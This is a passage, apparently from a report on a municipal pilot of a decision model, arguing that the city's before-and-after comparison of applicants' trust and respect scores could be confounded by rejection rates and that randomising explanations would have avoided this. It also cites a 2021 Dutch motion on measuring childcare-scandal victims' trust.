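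The city could have learned more with little extra effort, because its routine surveys already cover whether applicants felt respected and whether they trust the city. Rejected applicants give much lower scores on both, so if the number of rejections changed during the pilot, comparing scores from before and during it could have made that change look like an effect of the model. The city could have avoided this by giving only a random half of the applicants an explanation. In July 2021, a motion by Azarkan and Van Raan (*Motie van de leden Azarkan en Van Raan*, 2021) had proposed that the government at least measure the trust of the childcare scandal's victims every quarter.
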